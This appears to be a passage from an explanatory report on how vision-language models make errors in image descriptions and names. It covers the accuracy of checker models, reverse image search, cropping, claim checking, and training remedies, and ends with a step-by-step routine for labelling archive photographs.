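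A larger share of warnings are also false when mistakes are rare. About 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained an error. Suppose a checker catches 60% of the wrong sentences and wrongly flags 20% of the right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC in the mid-70s allows. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would flag 39 wrong ones and 187 right ones, so about five in six warnings would be false.

Checkers are more useful for picking out sentences to keep. Among the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 (109B) rated highest, 5% were wrong, even though the checker's AUROC on those captions was only 67.8. An archive could build a smaller set of reliable descriptions this way, but it would also discard many correct ones.

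The checkers had several biases:

- They tended to approve a model's own captions. Llama 4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini did about equally well on captions by GPT-4o and ShareGPT4V, but on Llama 4's own captions the scores were 59.9 and 73.0. The bias was not equally visible everywhere. GPT-5 was the second-best checker of its own captions.
- They gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, right or wrong, although they saw each sentence alone. Opening sentences are often general, which may make them look safer.
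- They were worst at noticing wrong counts and objects facing the wrong way.

Learned language patterns may be part of the cause. When the sentences were paired with a random picture, Llama 4 (400B) assigned the wrong ones a higher probability on average than the right ones. The errors were things one would expect to read in a caption, so a checker that relies on plausibility will miss them.

Checkers also have trouble locating the mistake. When four models were told that a sentence contained an error and asked to find it, the best scored 24.2% on average precision. Models also scored very low when they had to mark wrong words in Gemini-3-Pro's long descriptions.

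Using two checkers usually works better than using one. Averaging the ratings of Llama 4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini raised the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions to 73.9, about four points above the better checker alone. The gain on Gemini 3 Pro's captions was under two points.

HalDec-Bench has no separate category for wrong names, so its scores don't measure how well a checker would catch a picture of the Space Needle labeled "Taipei 101". If a model misnames an obscure bird, a second model checking the answer may not know the species either.

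### Which warnings can an ordinary user get?

Anyone with a chat window can ask a model for its confidence, repeat a question in new conversations, or give the picture and the description to another company's model. Adding slight noise to the picture takes only a photo editor, though doing it ten times per image is practical only with a script. Word probabilities require a developer interface that returns them, and not every service offers one. Probes and attention scores require the model's internal vectors, which are available only for open models or to the companies that run closed ones. A probe also needs labelled examples to train on.

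For a description, the most useful of these is a strong checker from a different company, given one sentence at a time. Counts, directions and the minor objects near the end of a long description are worth having a person check even if they pass the checker.

A user can check a name by asking the model about the same image in several separate conversations. They need to be separate because a model that can see its first answer is likely to stick to it. If the names differ, none of them is reliable enough to publish without further evidence. If they agree, the name is more likely to be right, but a model that confuses two similar birds may give the same wrong species every time.

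## What makes the output more reliable?

Each remedy helps with only some errors. A web search can supply a name the model never learned, but it won't stop the model from describing a bicycle that isn't in the image. Checking the description claim by claim may remove the bicycle, but it won't add a coffee cup the model left out. The table gives one measured result for each main remedy. The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

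| Error | Remedy | Measured result | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model doesn't know | Image and text search | 14.4% to 49.4% right on four search benchmarks | Extra searches, and wrong names from similar pictures |
| Name it knows but misses | Training it to look for distinctive details | 35.6% to 37.7% of names right | Retraining |
| Missed details and crowded pictures | Cropping | About 5% more accurate image search | Slightly worse with only one thing in the picture |
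| Invented details | Checking each claim | 78.8% to 84.7% of claims right | 13 times slower |
| Invented objects | Adjusting the model's internal vectors | 51.4% to 29.2% of captions affected | Open models only, 19% slower |

### Searching with the picture

A model can't name a phone that went on sale after its training ended, however someone words the question. Reverse image search can help because it takes a picture as the query and finds similar pictures on the web. A model with access to this tool can use it as follows:

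1. The model crops the picture to the thing it has to name, such as a tower.
2. It sends the crop to the search service. The service in *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a published recipe for building such systems, returns similar pictures, their captions, related web addresses and the names of things it has recognised.
3. These names form a list of candidates. The model compares each one with the picture and chooses one or none.
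4. If the user also wants a fact, the model looks up the chosen name with an ordinary text search.

A system has to identify the person in an image before it searches for facts about them. *ToolSmith* (2026) gives the example of a question about a $50 million donation by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who was in the picture. One system started with a text search, without knowing who he was, and attributed the donation to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. When the system identified Hastings first, a single text search gave the right year.

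An archive can also search its own collection. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma and colleagues averaged the image and caption vectors of each captioned picture and stored the result. For a new picture and its question, they averaged the two vectors in the same way and retrieved the closest stored items.

### How much does search help?

*ModalSearcher* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of results with and without tools. Its model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to decide when and how to search, averaged 49.4% on four benchmarks with its tools and 14.4% without them. The original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 14.0% without tools, so the training taught the model to search but added almost no knowledge.

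Text search alone was not enough. When the researchers removed only the visual search tools, accuracy on two of the benchmarks fell by 12.1 and 12.5 percentage points. The original model lost only 2.4 and 2.8 points, so it had made little use of those tools. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that text search helped most models only a little and that image search added more. One exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, couldn't use the image search tool correctly and did worse with it. The best model on that benchmark got 47.6% right.

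These figures overstate what search would add for an ordinary photograph, because the benchmark questions are designed to require it. On one type of question in *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), every model scored 0% without tools. The questions also usually require more than a name. For naming alone, the closest comparison is on WorldVQA, where GPT-5.5 scored 20 points higher in StepFun's test with visual search than in ByteDance's test without it. The two companies may have run the test differently.

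A few searches are usually enough. *PixSearch* (2026) found that most of the gain came from the first two or three, and in *VisSearch-Bench* more tool calls didn't always mean higher accuracy. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (Huang et al.) found that search works less well outside English.

The condition of the picture matters too. *Fix Before Search* (2026) describes a small test with Google Lens, a reverse image search service. With clean pictures, the model answered 56% of 25 questions correctly. The researchers then damaged the pictures in ten ways, for example by rotating them or adding a watermark.

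| Picture used for the search | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Damaged | 35% |
| Damaged, then ideally corrected | 49% |
| Damaged, then corrected by an untrained model | 29% |
| Damaged, then corrected by a trained model | 46% |

Trying to repair the picture with an untrained model gave worse results than leaving it unrepaired. Each question counts for four points, so results for any single kind of damage mean little. Still, it would be sensible to turn a scan the right way up before searching.

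### When the right name is not on the list

A list of candidates makes the task easier, because the model can choose a name instead of producing one. But the model may then choose a plausible wrong name only because it was offered. For example, if the picture shows an obscure bird and the search returns only three related species, the model may name one of them when it might otherwise have correctly written "small brown bird".

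This does happen with pictures. On some of the questions where *ToolSmith*'s new tools made the answers worse, Google Lens had returned a similar but wrong entity. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that similar-looking but wrong evidence makes visual search harder to use safely than text search. A system can also answer wrongly when the right name is on its list, as the 2024 GPT-4V system did when it named Constance Wu instead of Awkwafina.

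*Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) tests a text-based system that matches names in historical documents to database entries. On four collections, the search step found the right entry for 83% to 89% of the names that had one. For names with no entry, it correctly returned nothing only 17% to 41% of the time.

Suppose a model names 100 pictures by choosing from a list or answering "none of these." The list includes the right name for 80 pictures, and the model chooses it for 76 of them and a wrong name for four. The list lacks the right name for the other 20. If the model answers "none of these" for 30% of those, it gives wrong names for the other 14, so 18 of its 94 names are wrong, or 19%. If it answers "none of these" for 80% of them, only 8 of 84 names are wrong, or about 10%.

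The list should therefore always include "none of these". In *Select, Don't Train* (2026), another study of text, the best system's F1 score rose from 86.3 to 90.7 when the scoring gave credit for correctly rejecting every candidate. The rise came from the change in scoring, so it doesn't show that the option improved the other answers. A specially trained Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score of only 53.1 for choosing "none" at the right times.

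A stricter rule is to have the model write a name before it sees any candidates. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a data-mining competition entry that did this. The system retrieved up to about 1,000 candidates by image and kept only those that matched the name the model had written. Two names matched if they had the same words, ignoring endings, or if one contained the other, so "Beetle" would match "Volkswagen Beetle". This guards against names that come only from the list, but it doesn't help when the model can't produce the name itself. Even GPT-4o produced only 40% of the names the team wanted, and it had particular difficulty with vehicles, plants and food.

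### Cropping and looking again

Cropping helps partly because models shrink large pictures, including any small lettering in them. If the user first crops the photograph around a sign, and the crop is within the model's size limit, the lettering keeps its full size.

The tests described earlier give some evidence that working with parts of an image makes the output more reliable. Closer crops reduced wrong denials in DO-Bench, and captions of separate pieces made photographs easier to find by keyword. In *PixSearch*, searching with only the relevant region worked better than searching with the whole picture, and searching with text alone worked worst.

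Cropping an image removes context. *M³-VQA* (2026) reports that splitting pictures into separate entities made image search about 5% more accurate overall, with larger gains for more complex questions. For pictures of only one entity, splitting made the search less accurate because it added noise.

A second look can also correct a description. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) describes a system that adds missed details to a caption and removes invented ones. To test it, the researchers gave GPT-4o the finished captions and had it answer POPE's yes-or-no questions. Precision and recall both rose, whereas most remedies for invented details leave recall unchanged or lower it slightly.

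The second question is safer if it doesn't suggest an answer, as in "What is written on the sign?" rather than "Doesn't the sign say 'Open'?" In the experiments with false claims, models often agreed with what the user suggested.

### Checking a description claim by claim

A long description is easier to check in pieces. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) tested CapMAS, a system that writes five captions, merges them, splits the result into short claims, checks each claim against the picture and rewrites the caption from the claims that pass.

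They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ordinary descriptions and with SimLoss, their own training method, which needs no captions. SimLoss pulls the model's internal vector for a picture towards the vector that a separate encoder produces for the same picture, and away from those of other pictures. This is meant to make the model keep the details that distinguish one picture from another.

The test used 400 pictures with long human descriptions. Precision is the share of claims that a judge model found to be supported. Recall is the share of questions about the picture that could be answered correctly from the caption alone.

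| Method | Words | Precision | Recall | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 348 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 8.7 |
| CapMAS | 190 | 84.7% | 60.0% | 115.3 |
| SimLoss | 115 | 84.9% | 59.9% | 5.8 |

Claim checking removed some of the errors without losing coverage, but it took 13 times as long. SimLoss did as well as claim checking and took less time than the original model, but it requires training the model first. Neither method added missing details. More specific descriptions also risk new errors. For example, SimLoss led the model to call an abstract driftwood moose a deer.

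The gain may be limited partly because models tend to accept claims even when they are wrong. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models acting as judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Given 100 claims, 79 of them right, such a checker would keep about 76 right claims and 16 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 79% to about 83%, not far from the measured result.

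The remaining error rate is also uncertain. In a separate count, Jain and colleagues found that 24% of the claims in an average CapMAS caption were still false (7.0 of 29.3), while the table implies 15%. The gain would probably be smaller for a leading model, whose mistakes are harder to catch, and for names that the checker doesn't know.

### Training models to invent less

Training can reduce invented details without a separate check, but the reward also has to penalize omissions. When Nguyen and colleagues rewarded an older model only for a low CHAIR score, it learned to mention fewer objects. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same problem in a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B. When a judge gave each description one overall score, training quickly reduced invented details, but the descriptions became shorter and left out more facts.

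The method in *ClaimDiff-RL* instead has Gemini 3 Pro compare the model's description with a reference description, list the differences and check each one against the picture. An omission counts as an error, and serious errors count for more. One version of the reward is

reward = 1 − (weighted errors) / (highest weight × number of differences)

Suppose there are five differences for the Seattle photograph. The model mentioned a bicycle that isn't in the photograph, a serious error with a weight of 1.6, and left out the coffee cup, a minor error with a weight of 1. The reward is 1 − 2.6/(1.6 × 5), or about 0.68.

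Changing the weights shifts the balance between invented and missing facts. In another version of the reward, which also accounts for errors in the reference description, equal weights gave an average of 2.18 invented and 0.49 missing facts per picture, while the heaviest penalties for serious errors gave 1.32 and 0.92. A developer can therefore choose a more cautious model, which invents fewer facts but omits more, or a more thorough one.

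The trained model did not get better at naming characters. On a separate benchmark, the version that also considers errors in the reference raised the F1 score for counting objects from 44.1 to 49.8, but the score for identifying characters fell from 44.5 to 43.1. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference descriptions and judged how many facts were invented or missing, so the trained model may partly have learned what Gemini prefers. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's judgements and agreed with 87% of them.

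Two other 2026 methods aim to reduce invented objects in older models with about 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) used preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Other models checked the pairs and repaired some of the bad ones. On a test that uses CHAIR's measures, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 53% to 36%. Preference training without the checks reached 38%, so the checks may have added little.

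Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced ResOT in *From Suppression to Repair* as a way to reduce invented objects in a model's descriptions without retraining it. They compared a model's internal vectors for 5,000 correct descriptions with those for false descriptions of the same pictures. As the model writes, ResOT moves the model's internal vectors towards the pattern for correct descriptions, and moves them further when they look more like the vectors for false ones. ResOT reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 51.4% to 29.2%.

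Both groups also measured coverage on AMBER.

| Method | Model | Captions with a hallucination | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training with checked pairs | LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9% → 25.5% | 51.7% → 49.6% |
| ResOT | LLaVA-1.5 | 35.4% → 25.1% | 48.7% → 48.2% |
| ResOT | mPLUG-Owl2 | 40.8% → 21.3% | 50.3% → 48.9% |
| ResOT | InstructBLIP | 36.3% → 31.1% | 52.8% → 52.9% |

ResOT kept recall almost unchanged, while preference training lowered it by about two points. Preference training also lowered recall on POPE, from 79.1% to 78.3%. ResOT works only with open models because it changes their internal vectors. Neither study shows that its method would help a current model, which already makes far fewer of these errors.

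### Training models to notice distinctive details

A model may fail to produce a name it has learned. Min and colleagues found that inserting a distinctive detail into a model's reasoning made it more likely to give the correct name, so they developed ClueRL, which trains models to look for such details themselves.

The training starts from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's:

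advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. ClueRL adds a second advantage for mentioning a distinctive detail, applied only to the words that state the detail. If the model mentions Saint Peter's keys but names the wrong painting, training can still reward the words about the keys while discouraging the rest of the answer.

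The test questions only asked what was in the picture, and the researchers removed everything in the tests from the training data.

| Model | Training | WorldVQA | SimpleVQA | ViQuAE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 17.5% | 43.6% | 36.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO | 18.3% | 43.9% | 39.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ClueRL | 19.0% | 45.1% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 20.5% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 35.6% |
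| Qwen3.5-9B | GRPO | 21.1% | 45.0% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ClueRL | 22.3% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 37.7% |

ClueRL raised the two models' average scores by 1.9 and 2.1 points. Rewarding right answers alone raised both by 1.2 points, so the reward for details added only 0.7 and 0.9. These gains are small, but they are unlikely to be pure chance because ClueRL came first on all three tests for both models.

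The training also made the 9B model more consistent. The number of pictures it named correctly in all eight attempts rose from 693 to 794, out of 2,264. On questions that asked for a fact about the thing in the picture, its average rose from 50.3% to 51.9%. But it still failed on more than three quarters of the WorldVQA questions, presumably in part because it had never learned many of the names, which search can supply but ClueRL can't.

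### Choosing the repair by the type of failure

If a model has the wrong name, searching for facts about that name won't help. *Learning to Search* (2026) trains the model on examples where it should search with the picture if the entity is wrong, and with text if the entity is right but a fact is missing.

Vo and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea. They used their probes to predict, before a model answered, which step was likely to fail. If the probes predicted success, the model's answer stood. Otherwise GPT-5 carried out one of four repairs, and the original model answered again:

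- For a degraded picture, GPT-5 generated a repaired version.
- For an unknown entity, it named and briefly described the entity.
- For a fact that the model knew but couldn't recall from the picture, the model named the entity itself and GPT-5 put that name into the question.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied the relevant facts.

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. The four models went from 5–12% to 40–47% on plants and animals, and from 22–32% to 55–64% on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

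Most of this gain came from outside the tested models. GPT-5 supplied the missing names and facts, and in most settings the repair for unknown facts helped the most. The image repair may also have added outside knowledge, because an image generator can draw plausible details that the damaged photograph no longer showed. Only the rewritten question relied on the tested model to supply both the name and the fact.

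The main results also report only accuracy before and after the repairs, so they don't show whether choosing a repair worked better than giving every question the same help or asking GPT-5 directly. Vo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest replacing GPT-5 with cheaper specialised tools.

### A routine for one picture

The routine below applies these findings to the Seattle photograph. Measurements support some of the steps, but none of the studies above tested the whole routine.

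| Step | What to do with the Seattle photograph | Measured support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Ask for everything visible, without names. Then ask about crops of the street, the woman's hands and the background. | Yes for crops. Leaving out names at first is untested. |
| 2. Propose names | Ask for the tower's name and the visible details that support it, in several separate conversations. | Yes for repeated questions. Asking for evidence has only indirect support, from inserted details and ClueRL. |
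| 3. Search | Run a reverse image search on a crop of the tower, and compare the results with the names from step 2. | Yes for search. Requiring a match is a reasonable precaution, with little direct testing. |
| 4. Check | Give another company's model the picture and one claim at a time, such as "The umbrella is red". | Yes, but checkers miss many errors and reject some correct claims. |
| 5. Allow "unknown" | Offer "unknown" or "none of these" for every name. | Mixed. Many models rarely choose it. |
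| 6. Ask a person | Send doubtful names to someone who can look for independent evidence. | Not measured as part of such a routine. |

For the tower, the model might propose "Space Needle" and cite the saucer-shaped top and three curved legs. If the separate conversations and the image search agree, the name can go into the record, though it could still be wrong. If one conversation gives "Taipei 101", or the search returns a different tower, a person should decide.

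Step 5 needs the most care. Most of the models tested by Lan and colleagues rarely chose "unknown", so an archive can't treat a name as reliable just because the model was free to decline. It should also send a name for review if the supporting details would fit many other things. For example, "a tall tower" describes Taipei 101 as well as the Space Needle, so the details need to include something more distinctive, such as the Space Needle's saucer.

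The woman with the umbrella should stay unnamed, and there is no good reason to run an image search on her face. The search could return a lookalike, and the archive would then put a stranger's name on her picture. A person can add her name if the photographer's notes identify her.

The full routine could easily take more than twenty model calls. Five conversations about the tower, one description, three crops and fifteen checked claims make 24, not counting the search. For a large archive, it may make sense to run only the first step on every picture and the remaining steps on pictures where a wrong name would matter.
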